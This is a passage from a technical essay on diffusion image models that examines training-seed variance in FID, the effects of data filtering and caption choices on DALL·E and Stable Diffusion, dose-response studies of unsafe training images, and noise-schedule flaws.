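In this experiment, training noise had at least as large an effect as the starting weights, which people often think of as the main thing a training seed determines. It is less certain that the noise has a larger effect, because a standard deviation estimated from 25 runs is uncertain by about 14 per cent. The order of the two figures could easily reverse if the experiment were repeated.

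It is also uncertain how the results are distributed across runs. Dufour and colleagues describe the runs that differed only in image order as mostly near-identical, with an occasional bad one. But in their appendix they report no small group of outliers in any condition, and 24 runs are too few to settle the question.

If the three sources acted independently, their variances would add up to the total. Instead they come to more than the total:

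$$\sqrt{0.336^2+0.294^2+0.221^2}\approx 0.50>0.438$$

Interactions between the sources would explain the excess. For example, a certain set of starting weights might do well only with certain training noise. The experiment that varies the weights and the one that varies the noise would both include this effect, so adding their variances would count it twice. An excess of this size could also arise by chance with so few runs, but a further experiment gives more direct evidence of interactions.

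In that experiment, Dufour and colleagues combined ten sets of starting weights with 15 pairings of image order and training noise. Two of the 150 runs failed. They then ranked the ten sets of weights within each pairing and measured how well the 15 rankings agreed. Agreement was 0.41 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The best set of weights overall came first in only five of the 15 pairings, and the worst came last in eight. Most sets finished in the top three with some pairings and in the bottom three with others.

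Some starting weights are therefore slightly better than others, but a developer cannot find a good set once and rely on it afterwards. A good pairing of image order and noise carried over even less, since its results with one set of weights barely helped predict its results with another.

### The same seed, different weights, the same score

The control in which runs differed only in rounding is perhaps the most informative part of the study. The networks' weights typically differed by 5 to 6 per cent, and in one run by 33 per cent, yet their average FIDs had a standard deviation of only 0.047.

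Even that figure probably overstates the difference. Repeated samples from one of these networks varied by 0.119, so averages of ten would vary by about 0.038 even if all the networks were identical, assuming each sample used independent noise. Differences in the networks' weights therefore account for almost none of the figure.

Someone who retrains a model with the original code, data, seed and type of machine should therefore get nearly the published FID, although the weights will not match. The distance between two models' weights is also a poor guide to how differently they perform. A neural network can usually represent nearly the same function with many different sets of weights, and rounding may mostly move it among these, though Dufour and colleagues do not test that explanation.

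### Larger models and longer training

Dufour and colleagues trained four sizes of SiT for two million steps, with 19 to 25 usable runs of each size, and measured FID every 100,000 steps. The table compares the first and last checkpoints in their analysis to show whether the effect of chance fades as the models improve.

| Model | Mean FID, 200,000 steps | Mean FID, 2 million steps | Standard deviation, first to last | Coefficient of variation, first to last |
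|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-S (smallest) | 71.2 | 41.1 | 0.75 to 0.31 | 1.06% to 0.74% |
| SiT-B | 46.2 | 23.3 | 0.48 to 0.29 | 1.05% to 1.24% |
| SiT-L | 28.9 | 14.8 | 0.43 to 0.25 | 1.48% to 1.72% |
| SiT-XL (largest) | 27.5 | 14.5 | 0.44 to 0.20 | 1.61% to 1.42% |

Across all sizes and checkpoints, the coefficient of variation of FID stayed between 0.74 and 2.06 per cent, with a median of 1.30. Dufour and colleagues conclude that neither scale nor computing power removes the effect of the seed. The absolute spread shrank by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4, but the average FID fell by nearly as large a factor. Improvements to a strong model tend to lower FID by less than improvements to a weak one, so the relative spread is the more useful guide for researchers improving strong models.

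A developer who started many runs and, to save money, kept only the one that looked best early on would often discard the eventual winner, because the rankings change during training. The rank correlation between the seeds' order at 200,000 steps and at two million was between 0.39 and 0.61, depending on model size, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. By 1.1 million steps, the correlation with the order at two million had risen to between 0.65 and 0.81. Dufour and colleagues call early selection nearly random, which is a little strong for correlations of this size.

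Chance can have a much larger effect when training is close to unstable. In a separate experiment, Dufour and colleagues trained networks for 100,000 steps at ten learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step, with ten seeds for each rate and model size. At the highest rate, three of the ten SiT-S runs and one of the ten SiT-XL runs broke down, while the rest trained normally with the same settings. The failed SiT-S networks had FIDs above 300. Among the runs that didn't break down, average unguided FID was best at this rate, so a developer who tried each rate once could choose it without seeing the risk.

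### What a lucky seed is worth in computing time

A small difference in FID can correspond to a large difference in training time, because FID improves slowly towards the end of a long run. Dufour and colleagues took the FID that the unluckiest seed reached after two million steps and checked when the luckiest seed first reached it. The unluckiest seed needed 1.25 times as many steps for SiT-S and 1.82 times as many for SiT-L. For SiT-XL, the main text gives a factor of 2.0 and an appendix table gives 1.82. These factors correspond to the luckiest seed reaching that FID at 1 million and 1.1 million steps, which are one checkpoint apart.

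Nobody can pick the lucky seed in advance. The saving comes from comparing the best and worst of about 20 finished runs, and finding the lucky seed takes far more compute than it saves. The difference matters for judging other people's claims. If a paper reports that a new method trains 1.3 times faster, based on one run of each method, luck could account for the whole improvement on an architecture like this one.

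### Guidance changes the ranking

The scores so far come from images generated without guidance. Dufour and colleagues also searched for the best guidance setting for each of the 250 combinations of training seed and sampling seed. They started with the interval from 1 to 2, compared FID at two points inside it, discarded the part beyond the point with the worse FID, and repeated until the interval was narrower than 0.01. This took about 14 FID evaluations per combination.

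With tuned guidance, the average FID fell from 34.7 to 7.4, and the coefficient of variation between training seeds fell from 1.26 to 0.67 per cent. Training still caused more deviation than sampling, but the ratio between the two fell from 3.2 to 1.9. Guidance must therefore be able to correct some of the differences between the networks that appear without it.

Guidance also changed the ranking of the seeds. The rank correlation between the unguided and guided scores was 0.73, and eight of the 25 networks moved by at least five places. A developer who chooses a network by its unguided FID and then releases it with guidance may therefore have picked the wrong one. Guidance needs to be set precisely, because an error of 0.05 in the setting changed FID by about as much as drawing a new sample.

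Which network ranks best also depends on how the scores are summarized. The network with the lowest average over its ten unguided samples did not have the lowest single score, so a paper that reports the best of several samples measures something different from one that reports the mean.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher trains one SiT-B network with an old recipe and one with a new recipe, and the new network's FID is 0.5 lower. The training seed alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 0.44. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation $\sqrt2$ times as large, or 0.62, so the gap is only 0.8 standard deviations. Two equally good recipes would produce a gap of 0.5 or more about 42 per cent of the time.

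More seeds reduce the uncertainty. If the researcher trains $n$ networks with each recipe and compares the averages, the standard error of the gap is

$$\mathrm{SE}=0.44\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

| Training seeds per recipe | Standard error of the gap | A gap of 0.5, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 2.1 |
| 13 | 0.17 | 2.9 |

A common rule of thumb is that a gap should be at least two standard errors. To meet it, the researcher needs seven seeds per recipe, or 14 training runs. But the measured gap varies around the true one, so if the true gap is exactly 0.5, the researcher will measure a gap of at least two standard errors only a little more than half the time. About 13 seeds per recipe would raise that chance to roughly four in five.

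Dufour and colleagues advise readers to treat any gap below about 2 per cent as inconclusive, and elsewhere give a stricter limit of 3 to 4 per cent. The stricter limit is better for comparing two single runs, because with a coefficient of variation of 1.3 per cent, two standard deviations of the difference come to 3.7 per cent.

The problem is worse for stronger models, because the gaps between them are smaller. Dufour and colleagues note that published methods are often only 0.1 FID apart. At an FID of 15, a coefficient of variation of 1.3 per cent means a standard deviation of about 0.2, so researchers would need about 31 seeds per recipe for a gap of 0.1 to equal two standard errors. Few research groups could train that many models, and FID therefore probably cannot confirm many of the small improvements in the literature.

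*Midpoint Generative Models* (Shlenskii, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a generator that makes an image in one step, reports such a gap. On CIFAR-10, one amount of added noise gives an FID of 2.27 and another gives 2.34, with a single score for each. By the limit derived from SiT, this 3 per cent gap is too small to show which setting is better. The right limit for this generator could well be different, because it is trained against a second network, and Shlenskii and colleagues warn that such training can be unstable.

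### How much a 1.3 per cent spread matters

Chance seems to matter much less than the larger choices in a recipe, such as model size. After two million steps, the smallest and largest SiT models differ by almost 27 points of FID, while the standard deviation between seeds is 0.2 to 0.3 for all four sizes. A different seed could not plausibly close that gap, so the seed matters mainly when two recipes already have similar scores.

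Zhao, Xing and colleagues (2026) report an even tighter spread in *NoiseRater*. They trained a small diffusion transformer on ImageNet and repeated several training methods with different seeds. FIDs were around 60, and the standard deviation between runs was only 0.02 to 0.13 FID, or at most about 0.2 per cent.

This does not contradict the larger spread for SiT, because the runs shared most of their history. All of them resumed from a single network that had already trained for 400,000 steps, so they had the same initial weights and trained on the same images and noise until the last 80,000 steps. The seed that Zhao and colleagues varied also did not control the starting noise for generated images. If they scored every run with the same starting noise, as seems likely, their figures leave out most of the sampling variation too.

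Each configuration had only two or three runs, so the standard deviations are very rough estimates. With three runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a standard deviation extends from about half the measured value to about six times it, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

The small spread among runs that differed only in their last 80,000 steps suggests that the effects of chance build up over a longer period. Each training step adds fresh noise, and if the most recent noise determined the final network's quality, these runs should have differed almost as much as completely separate runs. The slow change in the ranking of the SiT seeds also fits this explanation.

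Zhao and colleagues also tested whether some training noise is more useful than other noise. They trained a second network to score noise patterns for a given image, class and noise level, rewarding it for choices that improved denoising on images held out from training. Training the main model on the highest-scoring of four candidate patterns each time lowered its average FID over three runs from 61.67 to 59.96. In a single run, training on the lowest-scoring candidates gave an FID of 64.43, compared with 61.69 for ordinary training.

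The noise a model happens to receive can therefore affect what it learns. But always choosing the best of four noise patterns is a change of recipe that keeps pushing the model in one direction. An ordinary run draws millions of patterns, so the helpful and unhelpful ones nearly balance out, and its luck can be only slightly better or worse than average.

The best current estimate of the spread between complete training runs is 1.3 per cent, from Dufour and colleagues. It covers only one architecture, one dataset and one score, and they leave open whether text-to-image models, or models that work directly on pixels, vary more or less.

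### Is the variation harmless?

In *Calibrated Chaos*, a 2023 paper on image classifiers, Keller Jordan argued that variation between training runs is largely harmless and unavoidable. Repeated runs of a classifier often differ noticeably in test accuracy, and Jordan found that this came mostly from the limited size of the test set. Each network gets a slightly different selection of the difficult images right, and these differences do not cancel exactly over so few images. The networks would be almost equally accurate over the whole population from which the test images came, so a network that did unusually well on one test set should have little advantage on another from the same population.

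This part of the argument does not apply well to FID. The equivalent test is to generate new images from the same network and score them again. Dufour and colleagues did this ten times for every network, and the good networks stayed good. Sampling accounts for a deviation of only about 0.04 in a network's average score, while the averages differed by 0.44. The persistent differences between networks therefore cannot come from the particular images each network generated. Dufour and colleagues scored all networks against the same real images, however, so a different reference set could in principle change the order.

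Jordan argues that the variation is unavoidable if the networks are well calibrated as a group. In that case, of the images that 70 per cent of the trained networks label as cats, about 70 per cent really do show cats. Each network must give each image one label, so these two percentages can match only if the networks disagree with each other.

Denoising does not involve this choice, because the best output for an ambiguous picture is an average of the possibilities. Any number of networks can produce the same average, so the training objective does not require them to differ. Variation between diffusion models is therefore a sign that training is finite and imperfect. Better training methods might reduce it, but the longer runs and larger networks tested so far have not reduced it relative to FID.

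The two kinds of model also seem to respond differently to tiny disturbances. Jordan attributed most of the variation between classifiers to training's sensitivity to its initial conditions, regardless of what differed between runs. In the SiT networks, rounding errors changed the weights considerably but barely changed FID. FID changed noticeably only when the noise, starting weights or image order differed.

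A chance difference of 0.4 in FID, at a level of 35, may well be invisible to someone looking at the pictures, though Dufour and colleagues do not report a test with human viewers. It is still enough to mislead a researcher who is deciding which of two similar recipes is better.

### Similar pictures, different scores

The convergence experiments asked whether paired images were recognisably alike, whereas FID responds to small differences that many images share.

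Suppose one network renders fur and grass slightly more softly than another. Paired images are still easy to match, with the same animal in the same position. But the softer texture shifts the features of many images in the same direction, so the shift remains in the average over 50,000 images, whereas random differences would mostly cancel.

The effect on FID can be surprisingly large because the score contains a squared distance. In an invented example, the average features of one network's images lie 4 units from those of the real images, which adds $4^2=16$ to FID. A second network's average lies 4.08 units away, which adds 16.65. The 2 per cent increase in distance raises FID by 0.65, more than the standard deviation between the SiT-B seeds. Small changes in the covariance of the features can add to FID in a similar way.

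Dufour and colleagues illustrate this with images that SiT-XL networks generated from the same starting noise at different levels of quality. Each row shows one scene, which stays recognisable as FID falls from 43 to 3.6. A difference of 1 or 2 per cent in FID between seeds is therefore consistent with nearly identical pictures.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the agreement between models was incomplete, so some images could differ more substantially. Dufour and colleagues rely on that earlier work for the claim that independently trained networks share a map, and do not report how closely the images from their own 25 networks match. The evidence for shared maps and the evidence for differing scores therefore come from different models, trained on different images.

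## Third view, on data: small changes in the training set redirect the model

Two models trained on separate sets of face photographs can draw nearly the same picture from the same noise. In the experiments that showed this, researchers split the photographs at random, so both sets contained about the same mix of faces. But a filter for nudity, for example, removes some subjects far more often than others. A model trained on the remaining images may behave differently on those subjects and much the same everywhere else.

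The third view agrees with the first that the training images determine what a model learns. The two views differ on how similar two datasets must be before their differences stop mattering.

### What a filter did to DALL·E 2

In 2022, OpenAI described how it had prepared the training data for DALL·E 2, a text-to-image model that learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. The company trained classifiers to recognise violent and sexual images and removed whatever they flagged, which was roughly 5 per cent of the dataset. Most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's rules, because the company had set the thresholds to catch nearly everything objectionable.

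To check the filters, the company trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with identical settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. When asked for explicit content, the filtered model produced less of it, as intended, but it also sometimes drew fewer women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men.

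OpenAI suggests two causes: the original dataset may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers themselves may be biased. The filters used only the images, so the captions could serve as a separate check. After filtering, the word "woman" appeared 14 per cent less often in the captions, and "man" 6 per cent less often.

The company corrected the imbalance by giving the remaining images different weights in the training loss. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image $y$ came from the full dataset or the filtered one, and used the ratio of the two probabilities as the weight:

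$$w(y)=\frac{P(\text{full}\mid y)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid y)}$$

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of having come from the full dataset, the image's weight is $0.8/0.2=4$, so errors on it count four times.

In a hypothetical dataset of 50,000 images of women and 50,000 of men, a filter removes 10 per cent of the images of women and 2 per cent of the images of men.

| | Women | Men |
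|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Images the filter removes | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Images left | 45,000 | 49,000 |
| New share | 47.9% | 52.1% |
| Correcting weight | 1.044 | 0.959 |
| Images left × weight | 47,000 | 47,000 |

The weight for women is their old share divided by their new one, $0.5/0.479=1.044$. The weighted groups are equal again, though the model still has fewer different pictures of women to learn from.

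When OpenAI tuned its filtered model with weights of this kind, the output for the problem prompts came much closer to the unfiltered model's. In the weighted captions, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1 per cent of their original values.

### A small percentage can be a large change for one subject

OpenAI's figures look too small to explain the missing women among the chief executives. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common at first, cuts of 14 and 6 per cent would have lowered the share of "woman" only from 50 to 47.8 per cent. The post does not explain the mismatch. It describes one model of each kind and gives no counts for this prompt, so chance may have played a part.

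There is also good reason to expect large effects on particular subjects. A model asked for a chief executive relies mainly on what it learned from pictures with similar captions, so how often it draws a woman depends mainly on how many of those pictures show women. That number can change a lot with little effect on the average over the whole dataset.

Suppose the 100,000 images in the example include 1,000 swimmers, half of them women. The filter misclassifies swimwear as nudity and removes 300 of the 500 women and 10 of the 500 men. The totals in the table can stay the same, because these 300 are only 6 per cent of the images of women that the filter removes. Among the swimmers, though, the share of women drops from 50 to 29 per cent, and applying the table's weights raises it to only 31 per cent.

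A classifier that recognised this pattern would give each remaining picture of a female swimmer a weight of about 2.35. But OpenAI chose a simple classifier that responds to broad categories, because a more powerful one might have learned to imitate the filter. The weights could therefore fail to compensate when the filter removes pictures of a narrow subject. Reweighting also cannot restore a subject if the filter has removed every picture of it.

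The number of images removed is also a poor guide to the effect of a large cut. OpenAI also searched the dataset for near-duplicates, such as the same drawing of a clock showing different times, and kept one image from each group. This removed almost a quarter of the dataset, about five times as much as the content filters, yet human judges slightly preferred a model trained on the smaller dataset. The cut did affect copying. Before it, a few hundred of 50,000 prompts taken from the training captions had returned a copy of the matching training image, and afterwards none did.

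For the next version, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women.

The people DALL·E 3 drew by default tended to look White, female and young. OpenAI changed much else besides the filters between the two versions and reports no comparison that isolates their effect, so this result doesn't show that loosening them went too far. The company responded by adjusting ChatGPT, which rewrites users' prompts for DALL·E 3, so that the rewritten prompts specified a wider range of people. The defaults that users see in a commercial system can therefore come from outside the image model.

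### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the missing people

Stability AI ran into a similar problem in late 2022 with Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it trained on part of LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images from the web. A classifier estimated how likely each image was to be unsafe. The *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives a threshold of 0.1, which it describes as conservative, and which excludes images with even a modest estimated chance of being pornographic. The developers also required a score of at least 4.5 from a program that predicts how attractive people will find an image.

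When users protested, Emad Mostaque, who then led the company, replied that no critic had explained why a published model should include both adult content and images of children (The Decoder, *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*).

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reported that the new dataset had greatly improved pictures of architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes. The filter had also drastically reduced the number of people in the data, and users had to work harder to get good pictures of them. If that account is right, the new dataset made the model better at scenery than at people, probably without anyone intending it.

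Version 2.1 followed within weeks. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* lists a threshold of 0.98, which removes only images that the classifier is almost certain about. The developers trained the 2.0 base model for another 220,000 steps, about 16 per cent of the 1.4 million it had already had. Stability AI reports better anatomy and hands, and more art styles.

The company made these remarks about its own product and gave no measurements. Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, so at least two changes could explain how it differs from version 1. The step from 2.0 to 2.1 is a cleaner comparison, but the extra training might have improved hands and anatomy even with the old filter.

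*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), a paper by outside researchers, measured the inappropriate images that Stable Diffusion 2 still produced after its training data was filtered. Applying a safety method during sampling to the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 reduced such images more than filtering the training data did for version 2, and combining the two worked best.

### A controlled dose of unsafe images

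In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's behaviour changes as the share of one kind of image rises, which none of these cases shows. They trained the same 1.2-billion-weight flow-matching model on seven versions of a dataset.

The researchers began with 7.94 million images made by other image generators. The classifier LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 (1.2 per cent) as unsafe under nine categories, such as violence, nudity and weapons. The researchers made one version of the dataset without the flagged images and two with a higher unsafe share, by adding duplicates of flagged images. They also made three smaller versions. They trained every model for 100,000 steps with the same settings and training seed.

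Each model then generated images for 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, meaning prompts likely to produce unsafe images. LlavaGuard classified the images as safe or unsafe.

| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images, with duplicates | Unsafe output, all prompts | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
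| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 0.6% | 23.8% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 1.5% | 29.0% |

Unsafe output rose with the share of unsafe images in the training data, steeply at first and then hardly at all. Three other classifiers gave quite different absolute rates but showed the same pattern. The rates changed with the training seed, but models trained on no unsafe images still produced less unsafe output on average than those trained on 1.2 per cent. A model three times as large gave nearly the same results as the smaller one at each of these two shares, but this does not establish how the largest commercial systems would behave.

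Friedrich and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve of a kind common in pharmacology:

$$q(p)=16.6+10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16}+p^{1.16}}$$

Here $p$ is the unsafe share of the training images and $q$ the unsafe share of the output, both in per cent. On this curve, half of the possible increase in $q$ has happened by $p=1.2$, and $q$ never exceeds about 27. The exact shape is uncertain because the curve has four adjustable numbers and the experiment tested only four values of $p$, so a close fit was nearly guaranteed.

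#### Proportion or number?

A dataset with a larger share of unsafe images usually contains more of them too, but the smaller datasets make it possible to separate the effect of share from that of number. The datasets in the second and last rows of the table contain the same 96,000 unsafe images, but the last has far fewer safe ones. Unsafe output was 20.6 per cent with the larger dataset and 26.2 per cent with the smaller one. With the share held at 1.2 per cent, cutting the dataset from 7.9 million images to 1 million reduced the number of unsafe images eightfold but made no statistically significant difference to unsafe output.

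At 100,000 images, the rate was higher even though the share was the same 1.2 per cent. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in such a small dataset.

The length of training complicates the comparison. Each run processes 25.6 million training examples (100,000 steps of 256 images), whatever the size of the dataset. About 310,000 of those examples are unsafe when the unsafe share is 1.2 per cent, and about 2.5 million when it is 9.6 per cent. So the model in the last row trained on each unsafe image about eight times as often as the model in the second row. This repetition might have made it less safe, regardless of the share of unsafe images.

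To check this, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model for 200,000 steps on a dataset with 0.6 per cent unsafe images. During the second half of the run, the number of unsafe examples it had processed doubled, but the unsafe share of its output rose only from 18.4 to 18.8 per cent. This would be expected if training brings the denoiser close to the best estimate for its dataset, because that estimate depends on the mixture of images and not on how many times the network trains on them. But the check is a single run with a low share of unsafe images, and the researchers limit their claim about proportion to a fixed amount of training.

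#### Who notices the change

About 1 per cent of images from harmless prompts were unsafe whatever the training mix, so the whole increase came from the adversarial prompts. The likely reason is the same as with the swimmers. Flagged images are only 1.2 per cent of the dataset, but they may be most of the pictures that resemble what an adversarial prompt describes. Removing them would therefore take away much of what the model could learn about those subjects, while barely affecting what it learns about ordinary ones such as kitchens or dogs.

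The result for harmless prompts has limited precision. Each model produced between 5 and 15 unsafe images from 1,000 prompts, so a change from 1.0 to 1.3 per cent could easily have gone unnoticed. Such a change might matter for a service that generates millions of images a day.

Some kinds of unsafe image also affected the output more than others. Weapons made up 37.5 per cent of the flagged training images and nudity 27.9 per cent. Yet when the unsafe share of the training set rose from 0 to 1.2 per cent, nudity accounted for 1.8 points of the increase in unsafe output and weapons for only 0.8. Perhaps a model can learn to draw weapons from safe images but needs examples of nudity to draw nude bodies, though the experiment does not test this.

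#### What filtering could not remove

The model trained without any flagged images still gave unsafe output 16.6 per cent of the time. The filter could have missed some unsafe pictures, so Friedrich and colleagues built a stricter dataset that admitted an image only if all four classifiers judged it safe. This discarded another 14.7 per cent of the images and lowered the rate only to 13.6 per cent. A model trained on 1.5 million real photographs that LlavaGuard had passed as safe gave unsafe output 23.1 per cent of the time. That dataset was also much smaller and had different captions, so the realism of the photographs may not explain the higher rate.

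The researchers also generated 16 images for each of 256 prompts with the fully filtered model. For 57 per cent of the prompts, none of the images were unsafe, and for 2 per cent all 16 were. The remaining 40 per cent or so produced unsafe images from some starting noises but not others. A user who keeps trying will therefore get unsafe images from more prompts than a single attempt at each suggests.

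Friedrich and colleagues think the model combines safe elements into unsafe scenes. A picture of a knife and a picture of a person lying down can each pass a filter, and a model that has learned both can put them together. Swapping the text encoder for one trained to avoid unsafe content lowered the rate to 9.6 per cent.

### Why FID misses the change

A developer who looked only at FID would have missed all of this. Friedrich and colleagues measured FID on images generated from captions of everyday scenes. The model trained on no flagged images scored 28.1 and the one trained on 9.6 per cent flagged images scored 27.7, a small difference that favours the less safe model.

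Everyday captions rarely describe anything unsafe, and on harmless prompts the models behaved alike. A change that appears only on unsafe prompts cannot affect a score computed from harmless ones. The researchers also measured how well images matched their captions and estimated how much people would like them, and again found no steady trend.

They also calculated FID on the adversarial test images. It was 40.4 with no flagged images, 40.3 at a share of 1.2 per cent and 42.8 at 9.6 per cent. The first increase in share raised unsafe output by 4 points but left FID almost unchanged. FID was worse at the highest share, but it was also worse, at 44.0, for the model trained on only 100,000 images, where the problem was lack of variety. It is therefore impossible to tell from FID alone which of the two problems a model has.

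The small spread in FID between training seeds therefore does not show that the models respond alike to unusual requests.

### Changing the words and keeping the pictures

A developer can also redirect a text-to-image model by changing only the captions. For a given prompt, the best denoiser averages over the images paired with that text, so new captions change the training target.

Captions from the web are often poor. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, describes how OpenAI replaced most of them with machine-written ones for DALL·E 3 in 2023. One picture of a bathtub, for example, had come with text about a plumbing website. The researchers trained a captioning model to write either a short description of the main subject or a long one that also covered the background, colours, style and any visible lettering.

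They then trained three image models of the same design on the same pictures, for 500,000 steps each. One model used only the original captions. The other two used 95 per cent synthetic captions, short for one and long for the other. They compared the models by CLIP score, which uses a separate network to measure how closely an image matches a text. Both models trained on synthetic captions scored slightly higher than the first when the prompts were original captions, and markedly higher when the prompts were long synthetic captions.

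The researchers also compared mixtures with 65, 80, 90 and 95 per cent long captions. Higher shares gave better results throughout, and they dropped the 65 per cent model midway because it did much worse than the others. DALL·E 3 was trained with 95 per cent long captions. It followed prompts far better than DALL·E 2, but Betker and colleagues warn against crediting the captions alone, because the new model had many other improvements that they could not test separately.

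A model also works best on prompts that resemble its training captions. Betker and colleagues note that if every training caption began with a space, the model would work badly on prompts without one. They kept some original captions partly to avoid such effects. A model trained on long descriptions likewise does best with long prompts, so they had GPT-4, a language model, expand short requests before passing them to the image model.

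Later work supports the general finding. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) improved an existing model by fine-tuning it on machine-written captions, but did not train one from scratch. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) mixed captions during training, choosing at random between an image's original text and one of five synthetic captions. This improved how well pictures matched their prompts, and picking among all five captions worked better than always using the one the captioner ranked highest.

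*Precision or Recall?* (2024) distinguishes a caption's precision, the share of what it mentions that is in the picture, from its recall, the share of what is in the picture that it mentions. Both helped, but precision mattered more, for human captions as well as synthetic ones. A caption that mentions a dog that isn't there is apparently worse for training than one that leaves out a real dog. The model that judged precision came from the same family as the one that wrote the synthetic captions, which may have biased the comparison.

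*i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, reports more than 300 controlled experiments with public datasets, mostly at 256×256 pixels. Models trained on long captions were stronger overall but did worse on short prompts. Rewriting the prompts reduced the problem, as it had for DALL·E 3. The choice of captioning model also affected the finished image model, so a recipe that specifies only "synthetic captions" is incomplete.

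### How much of each dataset

Most large training sets combine several collections, and developers must decide how much to draw from each. Zeng and colleagues combined twelve collections totaling 168 million images. Seven contained real images, three contained images from other generators, and two contained images made to teach lettering.

The simplest way to combine image collections is to pool everything, so that a large collection dominates. The alternative is to draw equally from each collection and repeat the images of the small ones, which Zeng and colleagues found to be a strong default. In a set of twelve collections, one with 2 million images would supply 1.2 per cent of the training examples under pooling and 8.3 per cent under equal weighting. Two developers could therefore download the same twelve collections and still train on quite different mixtures.

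Weighting the collections equally means repeating pictures from the smaller ones many times. The experiments processed 256 million training examples, so each collection would supply about 21 million, and the program would use each picture in a collection of 2 million more than ten times. Zeng and colleagues found that repetition did only marginal harm as long as the overall mixture was diverse. But their tests mainly measured how well the models followed prompts and rendered text, and would not detect copying, which OpenAI had traced to near-duplicates in its data.

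Other data choices mattered less than one might expect. A model already trained on a broad range of small images did not need an equally broad range of large ones to produce good large images. So the third view does not apply to every change in the data.

### A few thousand pictures at the end

The order of the training data also matters. Meta's Emu, from 2023, was tuned at the end of training on only a few thousand especially attractive pictures. A set that small would be a negligible part of a large training corpus, but it was all the model trained on during tuning.

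Friedrich and colleagues measured a side effect of this practice by tuning all seven of their models on Alchemist, a public set of 3,350 attractive captioned pictures. All four classifiers had judged every picture safe, yet unsafe output rose in every model, by 4.0 to 9.6 percentage points. In the model trained without flagged images, it rose from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent, almost as high as in the untuned models whose training data contained 5 or 9.6 per cent unsafe images.

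A later run produced the same 8.7-point rise after 1,000 tuning steps, a hundredth of the length of the original training. Filtering still helped after tuning, but less. The models with the lowest and highest unsafe shares were 9.8 points apart before tuning and 6.9 points apart afterwards.

Friedrich and colleagues suggest that tuning on safe pictures made the models more capable and their images more realistic, so that the models more convincingly drew what an adversarial prompt described and the classifier flagged the images more often. The safe pictures did not teach the models new unsafe subjects. Friedrich and colleagues see a similar pattern in 17 public models released since October 2022, among which the unsafe rate rose by about 6 points a year.

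DreamBooth, which Microsoft offers for Stable Diffusion 2.1, tunes a model on five to ten images of a subject so that it can draw that subject in new scenes. The developer wants this change and knows to check for it. Alchemist's pictures, however, were chosen for their looks, and a developer who checked only the looks of the results would have missed the loss of safety. Friedrich and colleagues did not tune a model on an equally small set of ordinary safe photographs, so it is unclear whether the attractive pictures caused that loss or any further tuning would have.

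## Third view, on method: architecture and training settings leave their mark

Up to version 2.1, Stable Diffusion had trouble producing a plain black picture. Prompts such as "Solid black color" or "A white background" returned images of medium brightness. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, traced the fault to the noise schedule. Models trained on the same pictures and captions can therefore still behave differently because of settings that look purely technical.

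### A trace of the picture in the noisiest step

Stable Diffusion's training uses 1,000 steps of increasing noise. At step $t$, the program mixes the compressed picture $y$ with noise $\varepsilon$ of standard deviation 1:

$$x_t=a_t\,y+\sqrt{1-a_t^2}\;\varepsilon,\qquad \mathrm{SNR}_t=\frac{a_t^2}{1-a_t^2}$$

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. It should be zero at the last step, because the sampler will start from pure noise. In Stable Diffusion's schedule, it is not:

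$$x_{1000}=0.068265\,y+0.997667\,\varepsilon,\qquad \mathrm{SNR}=\frac{0.068265^2}{0.997667^2}=0.004682$$

The noise is almost 15 times as strong as the picture at any one position, so no shape is recognisable. The picture's average is much easier to recover. A 512×512 image becomes four layers, or channels, of 4,096 values each. Averaging 4,096 independent noise values divides their standard deviation by 64, from 1 to 0.0156. If a channel averages 1 in the clean picture, it contributes 0.068 to the noisy average, more than four times the standard deviation of the averaged noise. The network learns to use this average because doing so lowers its loss.

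The clue is misleading during sampling, which starts from pure noise. This noise also has an average close to zero, typically within about 0.0156, and a network that treats this average as a trace of a picture will estimate a channel average of about $0.0156/0.0683=0.23$ at most. The image therefore starts out at medium brightness regardless of the prompt, and the later steps keep it there.

The same calculation for two other common schedules suggests why the problem was most obvious in Stable Diffusion.

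| Schedule | Picture's coefficient at the last step | SNR | Trace of a channel average of 1, in standard deviations of the averaged noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.068265 | 0.004682 | 4.4 |
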